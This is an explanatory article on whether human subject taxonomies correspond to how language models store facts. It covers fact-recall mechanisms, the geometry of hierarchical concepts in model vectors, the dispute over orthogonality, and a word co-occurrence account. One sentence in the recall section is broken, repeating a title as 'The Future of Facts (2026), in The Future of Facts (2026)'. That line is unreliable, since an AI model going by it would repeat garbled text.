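# Do human subject taxonomies match how language models store facts?

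## What it would mean for a taxonomy to match a model's stored facts

A taxonomy is a tree of categories in which each lower category falls under a higher one. Zoologists place whales under mammals and mammals under animals. Libraries and school curricula use looser trees, which put cell biology under biology and monetary policy under economics. A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. In doing so, it picks up many facts that it can later produce without consulting a source. Researchers who study those facts often use an existing tree to organise their work. They test a model subject by subject, look inside it for the concept "animal", or try to delete its knowledge of one field and keep the rest. Testing needs only a convenient list of topics, but deleting a field assumes that the field corresponds to something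 in the model.

Researchers disagree about whether human subject taxonomies match how language models store facts. Some hold that models acquire a tree much like the human one. Others attribute the tree shape to word statistics, meaning which words appear near each other in the training text. A third view is that subject headings are labels people attach to facts, with no counterpart in the model. These positions are hard to judge between while "tree" and "match" each have several meanings.

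### Three structures under one name

In an is-a tree, each link runs from a specific concept to a more general one, as from owl to bird. Linguists call this relation hypernymy, and experiments usually take their reference tree from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words. The links chain together, so a whale is an animal because it is a mammal. The tree also lets us infer that what is true of a category is true of its members. For example, whales breathe air because mammals do. This inference, called property inheritance, has exceptions (most mammals bear live young, while the platypus lays eggs), but it holds often enough to be a main reason for having the tree.

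A subject heading, by contrast, records who studies a fact. Librarians file the fact that mitochondria supply most of a cell's chemical energy under cell biology, and cell biology under biology. But a mitochondrion is not a kind of cell biology, and we can't infer anything about mitochondria from the fact that universities teach biology. A fact can also belong under several headings, and it stays the same when a university reorganizes them.

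A knowledge graph is a database of facts in the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Paris, capital of, France). It doesn't need a root or levels, and its links can form loops. Knowledge graphs are easy to confuse with taxonomies because they can include is-a links among their other relations, and most also keep a taxonomy of their entities.

Evidence about is-a trees does not carry over to subject headings. Experiments on is-a trees measure how a model represents concepts, whereas a subject heading covers facts. The members of an is-a category also resemble one another. Whales, seals and bats share properties, so they occur in similar sentences, and training on those sentences tends to give them similar vectors. The facts under economics include the date of a statute, the definition of elasticity and the birthplace of Keynes. These have little in common, so training that produces a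 tree of animals need not produce one for economics.

One experiment comes close to a direct comparison. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on five trees, including one of organisms and one of research topics. They used the model's internal vectors to compute a direction for each parent category. They then measured how often these directions identified an item's correct parent, and how often adding a different parent's direction made the model favor that parent. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, the two rates were 0.72 and 0.57 for organisms and 0.52 and 0.35 for research topics, which scored lowest of the five trees on both measures. The two trees are hard to compare because the topic tree is deeper and much larger. The topic tree also sorts topics, rather than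 facts, under fields.

### From text to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. The vector that the model has computed for a token at a given layer is that token's hidden state, and each layer updates it by addition:

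new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention output comes from a set of attention heads, each copying information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward output comes from a small network that works on each token separately. Mixture-of-experts models replace this network with many parallel ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding, with one vector per vocabulary token, turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

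The weights are the numbers in these matrices. Training sets them, and they persist between uses, while hidden states exist only while the model is reading a text. A stored fact therefore has to be in the weights. Most measurements in this field are of hidden states, which show what the model has retrieved from its weights for one particular text.

### How models recall facts

The standard account of recall began with the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that such a layer computes FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V, where x is the incoming vector, K and V are matrices of weights and f is a simple non-linear function. Each row of K is a key that matches some inputs better than others, and each row of V is a value that the layer adds to its output in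 proportion to the match. The team sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to read the 25 passages that activated each key most strongly. The students found a pattern for every key. In the lower layers the passages often shared a last word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television programmes. A key for television programmes resembles a subject heading, but a single key is a poor candidate for the place where a fact or a field is stored, because a typical input activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any individual value.

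Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method they call causal tracing to look for individual facts. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every hidden state. They then ran the prompt again with noise added to the subject's vectors, so that the model tended to lose the answer, Seattle. In further runs they restored one clean hidden state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one state in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs there had a much larger effect than restoring attention outputs (6.6 points at their peak against 1.6). They concluded that middle feed-forward layers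 recall a subject's properties, and they rewrote facts at that spot. Later work has shown, though, that finding a fact in a place doesn't amount to being able to edit it there, or the reverse.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between chosen tokens to trace how a model gets from a subject to an answer. Given "Beats Music is owned by", early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the company to the hidden state at the last token of "Beats Music". The relation, ownership, then passes to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute, Apple, from the hidden state at "Beats Music". Geva and colleagues observed this extraction step in about 70 per cent of predictions.

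Later work has kept the outline and unsettled most of the details. *The Future of Facts* (2026), in *The Future of Facts* (2026)

One survey of earlier work still places factual associations in the feed-forward layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, call that picture "simplistic and misleading". For 2,000 facts in each of two models, they searched for a set of layers that the subject's hidden state must pass through for the model to still produce the answer. The typical fact needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and in about 80 per cent of cases a second, deeper route also worked. They leave open whether a model uses the second route without intervention.

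The roles of attention and feed-forward layers also vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed earlier findings for GPT and Llama models, but in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than feed-forward layers. They used only 100 facts per model, and one of their three tests showed the effect poorly. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose that a subject's own vector holds all its attributes superimposed, and that the feed-forward layer only selects the one that matches the relation. For N subjects and R relations, the required vector length grows only with R·log N. When they wrote new facts into the subject vectors of small models trained on random facts, the feed-forward layer could often retrieve them without retraining.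 For full-sized models they have only correlational evidence.

Two further results concern how models organise stored facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found single neurons in early layers that give access to facts about one person or place. Suppressing the neuron for Barack Obama cut a normalised score for recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123 and barely changed recall about Donald Trump. Such neurons passed the test for 131 of 200 well-known entities in one Qwen model, with weaker results in six others. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that the form of the question also matters. They tracked a model through training and found that, in 47.9 per cent of the cases they could test, a fact it could already produce in one format, such as an open question, was not also available in other formats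 it had learned by then.

So there is evidence that models organise facts by entity and by question format, and that they spread storage over many layers. None of these accounts requires facts to be grouped by field of study. This is weaker evidence against such grouping than it may seem, because none of the experiments was designed to look for it.

### Four senses of matching

Researchers use three main tools for the search. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. It shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. An intervention changes hidden states or weights to see whether the model's answers change. A common form is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, prefer patching to probing because it tests whether the model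 uses the information. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct a model's vectors as sums of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. It helps because a model represents far more features than it has neurons and spreads them across neurons, a finding that *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes for newcomers.

With these instruments one can test at least four different claims, all of which people express by saying that a model "has" a taxonomy.

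| Sense of matching | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can state the tree | Asked in several formats, it puts items under the right parents | Placement no better than chance, or correct in one format only |
| Its vectors have the tree's arrangement | A probe recovers the place of items it has not seen | A shuffled tree fits the vectors equally well |
| Facts under one heading share weights or components | Disabling what some of the facts need harms others under that heading more than comparable facts elsewhere | The damage follows entity, relation or question format, whatever the heading |
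| A change to a node reaches what lies below it | Altering or removing the node changes the items below and spares the rest | Items below keep their old answers, or items elsewhere change as much |

Being able to state a tree is the least demanding of these, because a model could do it with a flat list of separately memorised memberships, such as whale under mammal and owl under bird. Sakata and colleagues' data show how much the tree a model can state may differ from the way its stored facts are arranged. They kept only items that all four of their models had placed correctly in a multiple-choice test. Even then, they could recover the right parent from the directions for research topics in only 53 to 69 per cent of cases, and pushing a hidden state towards another parent succeeded in 12 to 19 per cent. The method may explain some of the shortfall, since pushing also succeeded in only 12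 per cent of cases for organisms in the largest model.

Shared components are harder to establish or rule out. Elhelo and colleagues searched for the attention heads and neurons that a model needs for one fact in one question format. For the official languages of countries, removing these components lowered accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 per cent, but by no more than 8 per cent on the same fact in other formats or on other countries' languages. These facts were largely separable even though they are much more alike than the facts under any subject heading. But the search favoured components whose removal had little effect on other answers, so the result shows that separable components exist without ruling out shared ones.

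### The Corn Laws in all four senses

"Britain repealed the Corn Laws in 1846" belongs under both economics and history. The Corn Laws were duties and restrictions on imported grain. Economists cite their repeal as a step towards free trade, and historians know it as the measure that split Robert Peel's Conservative party. A knowledge graph would record the fact as Corn Laws, year of repeal, 1846, and an is-a tree would put the Corn Laws under trade laws, and trade laws under laws. Neither entry includes economics or history, and neither subject would appear in the three-step account of recall. In that account, the hidden state at "Laws" would take on attributes such as grain, Peel and 1846, the last token of the prompt would carry the request for a year, and an attention head would retrieve 1846.

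To test whether a model can state where the fact belongs, researchers can ask it for the field in more than one format. A good answer names both economics and history. Many test sets don't allow that answer because they give each item only one parent, as all five of Sakata and colleagues' trees do, so someone has to choose between the two fields before testing the model.

Double membership is less of a problem for the arrangement of vectors, since a vector can lean towards both economics and history. But it is hard to say which vector stands for the fact. The hidden state at "Laws" represents the Corn Laws, and it is used for every fact about them, including that Parliament passed the best-known one in 1815. It also shifts with the context, towards economics after a sentence on wheat prices and towards history after one on Peel. A probe that finds "economics" there may therefore be detecting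 the earlier sentence on wheat prices rather than the subject of the stored fact.

To test for shared components, a researcher could find the parts the model needs to give 1846, disable them, and test other facts. The model should get worse at recalling the relation between inflation and unemployment if it stores economics together, and the date of the 1832 Reform Act if it stores history together. If it stores facts by entity, as Yona and colleagues' neurons suggest, it should lose 1815 but keep the other two facts. If storage also depends on question format, the model may even give 1846 again when the researcher rephrases the question. A model with separate stores for economics and history would have to hold the repeal in both or in a part they share, and if they share a part, they are not separate.

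Changing a node means something different in an is-a tree than in a subject taxonomy. If someone teaches a model that import duties make goods cheaper, and the change passes down the is-a tree, the model should conclude that the Corn Laws made bread cheaper. Economics, as a subject heading, has no comparable property to pass down to the repeal of the Corn Laws, so the natural way to change the whole heading is to remove it. But the date of the repeal, 1846, is filed under both economics and British history. If the model still gives the date after the removal, some economics remains, and if it doesn't, some British history is gone too. The taxonomy doesn't determine which outcome is correct, so whoever removes the heading has to decide separately for each fact filed under more than one heading.

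## The view that models hold concepts in a human-like tree

People who hold this view start from what it takes to predict text. The name of almost any animal could follow "The vet examined the", but the name of a metal is unlikely. A model could learn this separately for dogs, parrots and trout, but it would need less room if all three shared one "animal" component and differed only in what was added to it. Proponents also argue that meaning is itself hierarchical, so a model that captures meaning well should capture the hierarchy too. On this view, training on text produces the tree without anyone building it in, and the tree is close enough to the human one that we can read it from the model's vectors.

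### Larger models and knowledge graphs

Some early evidence came from comparing neighbourhoods of concepts rather than trees. In *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) gave each of 20,000 common English words two vectors, one from a language model and one from an embedding of Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. Such an embedding tends to place linked entities close together. They used 16,000 of the words to find the rotation and scaling that best aligned the two sets of vectors (Procrustes analysis), then applied the same transformation to the remaining 4,000 words and checked whether each landed near its own Wikidata entity.

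With the best model, OpenAI's ada-002, more than 60 per cent of the words had their own entity among the 50 nearest, compared with 1.25 per cent by chance. Larger models generally aligned better than smaller ones in all four families (OPT, GPT, Pythia and BERT). The trend was less steady under a second method, which predicted each coordinate of the Wikidata vector separately. Some of the largest models did worse than smaller ones under this method, presumably because their longer vectors added noise. Ambiguous words were harder to match. In one comparison using ada-002, 81 per cent of words with a single meaning landed near their entity, against 68 per cent of words with four or more meanings.

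Christiansen and colleagues concluded that language models partly converge on a human-like organisation of concepts. The models they studied are now old. The finding also concerns taxonomies only loosely, because many of Wikidata's links are not is-a links. If Paris lies near France in both the model's space and Wikidata's, we still don't know whether the model places Paris under cities.

### A child's vector contains its parent's

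*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) gave the view a precise form. Its theory concerns the unembedding, the model's last step, which gives each token a score. The score is the dot product of the final hidden state and the token's unembedding vector: the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so adding a vector v to the hidden state changes the log-odds between two tokens by the dot product of v with the difference between their unembedding vectors. This change is zero when v is orthogonal, or at right angles, to that difference.

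Suppose that v(animal) is a vector for the concept "animal". Adding it to the hidden state should make animal words more likely. It should not change the odds between "dog" and "cat", because a vector that favoured dogs would stand for a mixture of "animal" and "dog". Nor should it change the odds between "car" and "flower". So v(animal) must have one dot product with all animal words and another, lower one with all other words. If we choose the origin of the space so that the lower value is zero, we get

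v(animal) · g(y) = |v(animal)|² if y is an animal word, and 0 if it is not

where g(y) is the unembedding vector of token y in suitable coordinates, and |v(animal)| is the length of the concept vector. Earlier work had treated concepts as directions, which have no length. Park and colleagues set the length so that this equation holds, which makes it meaningful to add and subtract concept vectors. They don't expect training to produce such vectors exactly, only dot products that cluster around the two values.

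Their main theorem relates a parent to its child:

v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0

The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a vector orthogonal to it. The difference v(mammal) − v(animal) has one dot product with all mammal words, another with all other animal words, and zero with everything else, so it represents the contrast between being a mammal and being some other animal. Adding v(animal) must not change that contrast, which requires the difference to be orthogonal to v(animal).

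The equation holds for birds and fish as well. If we subtract the bird version from the fish version, we get

v(animal) · (v(fish) − v(bird)) = 0

A researcher steers a model from bird to fish by adding v(fish) − v(bird) to the hidden state. This vector is at right angles to v(animal), so adding it doesn't change the state's "animal" component.

The guarantee applies to the vector, not to the total probability of animal words. Suppose a model gives bird words a probability of 50 per cent, fish words 1 per cent and non-animal words 49 per cent. A push that divides the weight of bird words by ten and multiplies the weight of fish words by ten leaves weights of 5, 10 and 49. The share of animal words falls from 51 to 23 per cent, although the "animal" component of the hidden state is unchanged. The guarantee is firmer for steering at the level of the parent, where a push from plant to animal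 should leave the odds between any mammal word and any reptile word unchanged.

Applied to the whole tree, the theorem implies that the vectors for mammal, bird and fish are the corners of a triangle at right angles to v(animal). Larger sets of siblings form shapes with more corners, called polytopes. The step from organism to animal is at right angles to the step from animal to mammal, so each level of the tree varies in its own dimensions. Earlier researchers had often linked hierarchies to hyperbolic space, a curved geometry with more room for branching, but Park and colleagues found no such connection in language models.

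### Why the coordinates matter

Right angles depend on the choice of coordinates. If we double the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halve the first coordinate of every hidden state, the model's output scores stay the same, but the angles between its unembedding vectors change. A claim about right angles in a model therefore needs a reason for preferring one set of coordinates.

Park and colleagues prefer coordinates in which two concepts are orthogonal if they can vary freely of each other, as the sex of a person in a text can vary independently of the language of the text. They call the dot product in these coordinates the causal inner product. To estimate it from a real model, they use a standard operation called whitening:

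g(y) = Cov(u)^(−1/2) · (u(y) − mean of u)

Here u(y) is the original unembedding vector of token y, and Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of all the unembedding vectors, which measures how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Subtracting the mean centres the vectors on zero. Multiplying by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix makes them vary equally in every direction, so their coordinates are no longer correlated.

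The results depend on whitening. When the team only centred the vectors, the predicted right angles did not appear. The team also had no equivalent operation for earlier layers, and their method covers only concepts whose words are single tokens. Sakata and colleagues set out to overcome both limits.

### The test on WordNet

The main test used Gemma-2B, an open Google model with vectors of 2,048 coordinates and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Park and colleagues took every WordNet category with at least 50 words in that vocabulary, 593 for nouns and 364 for verbs. A category includes the words of every category below it, so "dog" counts as both a mammal word and an animal word. For each category, they looked for the direction that best separates its words from the rest of the vocabulary while keeping them close to one another.

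They first checked that such vectors exist. They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of the category's words and projected the other 30 per cent onto it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When the team shuffled the unembedding vectors, so that each word received another word's vector, the held-out words also fell to about 0. A category's vector therefore captures something the category's words have in common, including words that weren't used to estimate it.

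Categories close together in the WordNet tree also had similar vectors, including siblings such as mammal and bird. The team measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. After shuffling, parents still resembled their children, because they still shared words, but siblings' vectors were nearly at right angles. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero, as the theorem predicts. The results were similar for verbs and for the noun hierarchy in LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta.

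The team also calculated how much a push at the parent level affects the level below. The table gives the average change in log-odds across all word pairs, with the standard deviation.

| Push | Change between the two parent categories | Child categories compared | Change between the child categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal and reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal and food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
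| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete and player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, the push from plant to animal multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170 and leaves the odds between mammal and reptile words about the same. Individual pairs still shift. A standard deviation of 1.22 corresponds to a factor of about 3.4 in the odds, so the push may well favour a particular reptile over a particular mammal. The change in log-odds is the same for every prompt, so these figures can be calculated from the unembedding matrix alone. They describe how a model's weights are arranged and were obtained without observing its output.

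The arrangement is in the weights, where stored knowledge must also be, which gives the view some support. But it is an arrangement of words, so the vector for "whale" could contain the whole "mammal" component even in a model that had never learned that whales breathe air.

### A concept with several parents

Some WordNet categories have more than one parent, so WordNet is not quite a tree. Park and colleagues kept only one parent for each of these categories when they computed the difference between child and parent. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes a structure that does not require choosing one parent. He objects that Park and colleagues define a concept only by the words that fall under it and leave out the attributes that make something a bird or a mammal.

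In Xiong's account, each attribute, such as "has feathers" or "lays eggs", has a direction in the model's vector space and a threshold along it. Things past the threshold have the attribute. With the thresholds absorbed into the choice of origin, a concept with the set of attributes Y is the region

R(Y) = all vectors v for which v · d(m) ≥ 0 for every attribute m in Y

where d(m) is the direction of attribute m. Each further attribute cuts away part of the region, so concepts with more attributes are more specific. If a bird is anything that can fly, has feathers and lays eggs, then adding "can hunt" gives a smaller region inside it, for eagles and other birds of prey. One concept is a kind of another when its region lies inside the other's.

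The result is a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a most general concept below both, called their meet, and a most specific concept above both, called their join. A platypus has fur and produces milk, so it lies in the region for mammals. It also lays eggs, so it lies in the region for egg-laying animals too. In a tree with both categories at the same level, it could go under only one, but in the lattice it belongs to their meet.

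Real vectors don't separate attributes this cleanly, so Xiong replaces the yes-or-no regions with degrees. He averages a concept's vectors over several contexts and records how strongly the average points along each attribute's direction. He scores whether A is a kind of B by checking to what extent A has the attributes that are prominent in B. For the meet of two concepts, he takes the lower of their two values on each attribute, and for the join, he takes the higher.

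Xiong also proves that attributes with thresholds always induce a complete lattice. But so does any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes, even one filled in at random, so the proof doesn't show whether the directions in a trained model match the attributes that things really have. To test that, he used WordNet's categories of animals, plants, food, events and cognition, and he reports evidence that the vectors encode lattices there. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to generate them and assign them to objects. Some of the agreement may therefore come from similarities between language models.

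The lattice would suit the Corn Laws better than a tree does, because they could belong to both a region for trade laws and a region for the institutions of nineteenth-century Britain. It is less useful for subject headings, because the facts under a heading share no set of attributes that could define a region.

### Right angles in nonsense categories

The most serious objection to the tree of right angles is that the method produces right angles regardless of what the model has learned. Golechha, Bushnaq and co-authors raise it in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, also presented at ICLR in 2025, where they call the results on orthogonality and polytopes "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

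They reran the original code on other material. In one test they used words for emotions and found that words for joy scattered around zero along the "sadness" direction. They had expected negative values, since joy and sadness are opposites. In another they invented five categories of roughly a hundred unrelated things each, and got similar right angles and polytopes. Finally, they replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one, and the animal categories still showed the same geometry.

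A small example explains how this can happen. Take a vocabulary of six tokens, the letters a to f, and vectors with six coordinates. Suppose that whitening has made the six vectors orthogonal, and give each a length of 1. Now make up a taxonomy in which a, b and c are "bleggs", and in which a is a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip". Golechha and colleagues write the vector for blegg as the sum a + b + c and state that the theorem holds for this taxonomy. With the sum, however, its first relation fails:

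(a + b + c) · (a − (a + b + c)) = (a + b + c) · (−b − c) = −2

The mistake is easy to fix. Park and colleagues' rule for the length of a concept vector gives the average of the three letters, (a + b + c)/3, instead of their sum. The average's dot product with a and its dot product with itself are both 1/3, so the difference is zero, as the theorem requires. The relations that compare siblings, such as lant and nant, hold with either the sum or the average. The corrected example therefore shows, as the critics intended, that a made-up taxonomy of letters satisfies the theorem even though no text teaches that a lant is a kind of blegg.

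Gemma has far more tokens than coordinates, so whitening can't make all of its vectors orthogonal. But random vectors with 2,048 coordinates are nearly orthogonal anyway. The cosine between two of them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.022. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the example should hold approximately in real models, and that a cosine near zero is not evidence of learned structure. Random vectors form polytopes even more readily. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and in high dimensions a random point almost never falls inside the shape formed by a modest number of others.

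### The reply and the split-data control

Kiho Park replied in October 2024 to an earlier, shorter post by the critics. Their fuller critique later added the six-letter example and the untrained matrix. Park pointed out that the critics had never estimated a vector for joy. When he estimated one from their word lists, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68. Neither pair of vectors is close to perpendicular. A positive cosine between sadness and joy also fits the theory, since both should contain the vector for emotion. The critics were still concerned about steering, because if opposites don't point in opposite directions, there is no obvious way to push a model from one to the other.

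Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines, and a second version added them. In one baseline, Park and colleagues replaced each child's parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosines were then far from zero, so the team correctly concluded that high dimensions alone don't explain the right angles. Under the theorem, a child's vector z contains the whole of its parent's vector r, which makes r orthogonal to z − r, not to z. Two random vectors will almost never satisfy this, because if z is unrelated to r, then z · r is about zero and r · (z − r) is about −|r|².

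Park and colleagues' own control supports the critics so far. They shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which made the categories meaningless, yet the cosines between the parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors were still near zero. Their explanation is similar to the six-letter example. All of a child's words are also among its parent's words, and this overlap is enough to produce the right angle when the vectors are estimated from all the words.

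They therefore reduced the overlap by drawing 70 per cent of each category's words, independently of the other categories, so that many of the words used for a child no longer counted towards its parent. The cosines stayed near zero with the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones, roughly nine times the standard deviation for random vectors.

A short calculation shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose all words have orthogonal vectors of equal length and a category's vector is the average over its sampled words. The expected cosine between the parent vector and the difference between child and parent is then about −0.24 if the child has half of its parent's words, and about −0.14 if it has a fifth. The cosine is negative because the child and parent are sampled separately, which makes the estimated parent vector longer than the part of it that the child shares.

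Golechha and colleagues don't address this control in the fuller critique. They argue that the plots of animal words and the similarities between categories are what one would expect by default, and they follow the original procedure, in which a child category's words all belong to its parent. Their objection therefore holds against the polytopes and right angles estimated from all the words. It doesn't explain why real and shuffled vectors differ when the samples are separate, or why sibling categories resemble each other only before shuffling.

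Still, the split-data result supports a weaker claim than that models hold concepts in a human-like tree. A parent category contains all of its children's words, so its average is a weighted average of theirs. The weighted differences between the children's averages and the parent's therefore cancel out, whatever the words are. Sampling the parent and children separately adds noise, which pushes the cosines below zero. Shuffled vectors are mostly noise, while the words of a real category are similar enough that any 70 per cent of them give nearly the same average. This explanation is only approximate, because Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimator than the average, though they describe the two as similar. If it is right, the control mainly detects that the words of a category have something in common.

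Many groups of related words do not form a taxonomy. "Inflation", "tariff" and "bond", for example, turn up in similar texts but are not linked by an is-a relation. A sharper control would compare WordNet's categories with groups like this one. Neither side reported such a test. The view may not depend on exact right angles, however. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) accepts that the hierarchical geometry is real, but traces it to which words occur near each other and argues that it does not require exactly orthogonal concept directions.

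## The view that the tree shape comes from word statistics

Articles about owls often mention birds and seldom mention metals. On the statistical view, regularities like this are enough to explain the tree, so the tree isn't evidence that some part of the model handles hierarchy. Nava and Wyart (2026) give the most detailed version of this view in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They argue that words close together in WordNet appear together more often in text, and that this alone would make the main directions of variation among word vectors separate the tree's broad branches first, then the finer ones.

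### Measuring how often words appear together

Let P(i, j) be the probability that a pair of nearby words in a text consists of i and j. If the two words were unrelated, this would equal P(i)P(j), the product of their separate probabilities. Nava and Wyart measure the departure from chance by

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½ (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

M is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, −2 for words that never appear together, and approaches 2 for words that appear together far more often than chance predicts. The values for all pairs form the normalised co-occurrence matrix, which largely determines the vectors that word2vec learns. Word2vec is a simple method that learns one vector per word from its neighbours in text and has no transformer layers. Earlier work had shown that its training makes the dot product of two words' vectors approximately equal to M.

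The theory's central assumption is that M depends only on the number of links between two words in the tree, so M(i, j) = f(distance). To check this, Nava and Wyart counted word pairs up to 16 words apart in English Wikipedia and sampled 5,000 pairs at each tree distance from zero to six. The average M fell roughly exponentially with tree distance, and they fitted the curve f(d) = 1.967·exp(−1.235d). The table applies this curve to a small tree in which organism divides into plant and animal, plant into flower and tree, and animal into bird and fish. The last column converts each value of M into a frequency relative to chance.

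| Links apart | Example | M on the fitted curve | Frequency relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bird and bird | 1.967 | 120 times |
| 1 | Bird and animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | Bird and fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | Bird and plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | Bird and flower | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

These are averages for the whole vocabulary, and individual pairs scatter around them. The theorems ignore the scatter.

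### The seven-word tree

The main directions of variation are the eigenvectors of the matrix. An eigenvector gives each word a value, and applying the matrix to these values multiplies them all by the same factor. This factor, the eigenvalue, measures how far the word vectors spread along that direction.

Nava and Wyart prove two theorems for trees in which every node above the lowest level has two children. The first requires only that M depend on distance, and it limits the eigenvectors to two forms. A level pattern gives the same value to all words at the same depth. A split pattern belongs to one node and gives opposite values to the node's two branches and zero to every other word. The second theorem also requires f to be positive and to fall with distance. The largest eigenvalue then belongs to a level pattern with the same sign everywhere, and the strongest split at a higher node has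 an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the strongest split at a lower one. Similar results hold for trees with more children per node.

We can check this on the seven words. For the split between plants and animals, give plant the value a, flower and tree the value b, animal −a, bird and fish −b, and organism 0. To multiply by the matrix, replace each word's value with the sum of all seven values, each weighted by f at the right distance. The new values for plant and flower are

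plant: a(f(0) − f(2)) + 2b(f(1) − f(3)) = 1.801a + 1.047b

flower: a(f(1) − f(3)) + b(f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)) = 0.524a + 2.105b

Organism stays at 0, because it is equally far from both branches and their contributions cancel. For an eigenvector, the new values must be λa and λb for some number λ, which requires

(1.801 − λ)(2.105 − λ) = 1.047 × 0.524

The solutions are 2.71 and 1.20. At 2.71, b is 0.87a, so plant, flower and tree lie on one side and animal, bird and fish on the other.

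The split between flower and tree is simpler. It assigns 1 to flower, −1 to tree and 0 to every other word. Plant is one link from both flower and tree, so its new value is f(1) − f(1) = 0. Organism and every word in the animal branch are also equally far from the two, so their new values are 0 too. The new value for flower is f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166, so the eigenvalue is 1.80. The split between bird and fish has the same eigenvalue.

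| Direction | Values | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| All words on one side | Organism 1.03, plant and animal 1, the other four 0.60 | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | Plant 1, flower and tree 0.87, with the opposite values for animals | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1 and −1 | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1 and −1 | 1.80 |

The remaining eigenvalues are 1.73 and 1.06, for two more level patterns, and 1.20, for a weaker plant–animal split in which parents and children take opposite signs. If none of the words appeared near each other more often than chance, all seven eigenvalues would be 1.967 and no direction would stand out. Co-occurrence within the plant and animal branches raises the eigenvalue of the broad split to 2.71, while co-occurrence between siblings lowers the eigenvalues of the fine splits to 1.80. The order from coarse to fine therefore follows from the co-occurrence counts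 alone.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory more widely, Nava and Wyart began with 17,566 WordNet nouns that are single tokens in Gemma 2B. Removing ambiguous cases left 11,735 word-meaning pairs. They gave each meaning a single parent and sampled trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root words such as "organism" and "cognition". For each tree, they compared the k strongest predicted directions with the k strongest observed ones. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and averages k/15 if they are unrelated. They compared sets rather than individual directions because directions with equal eigenvalues, such as those for the flower–tree and bird–fish splits, can be replaced by combinations of each other.

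The scores were well above those for shuffled words, both for word2vec and for Gemma's unembedding. They also exceeded a stricter baseline, which kept each tree's 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions. The similarity of the words in a tree therefore does not explain the result by itself. Nava and Wyart report the fit as curves rather than as a single overall score. With seven-word trees, which allowed 144 roots, alignment was higher than the stricter baseline for most but not all roots.

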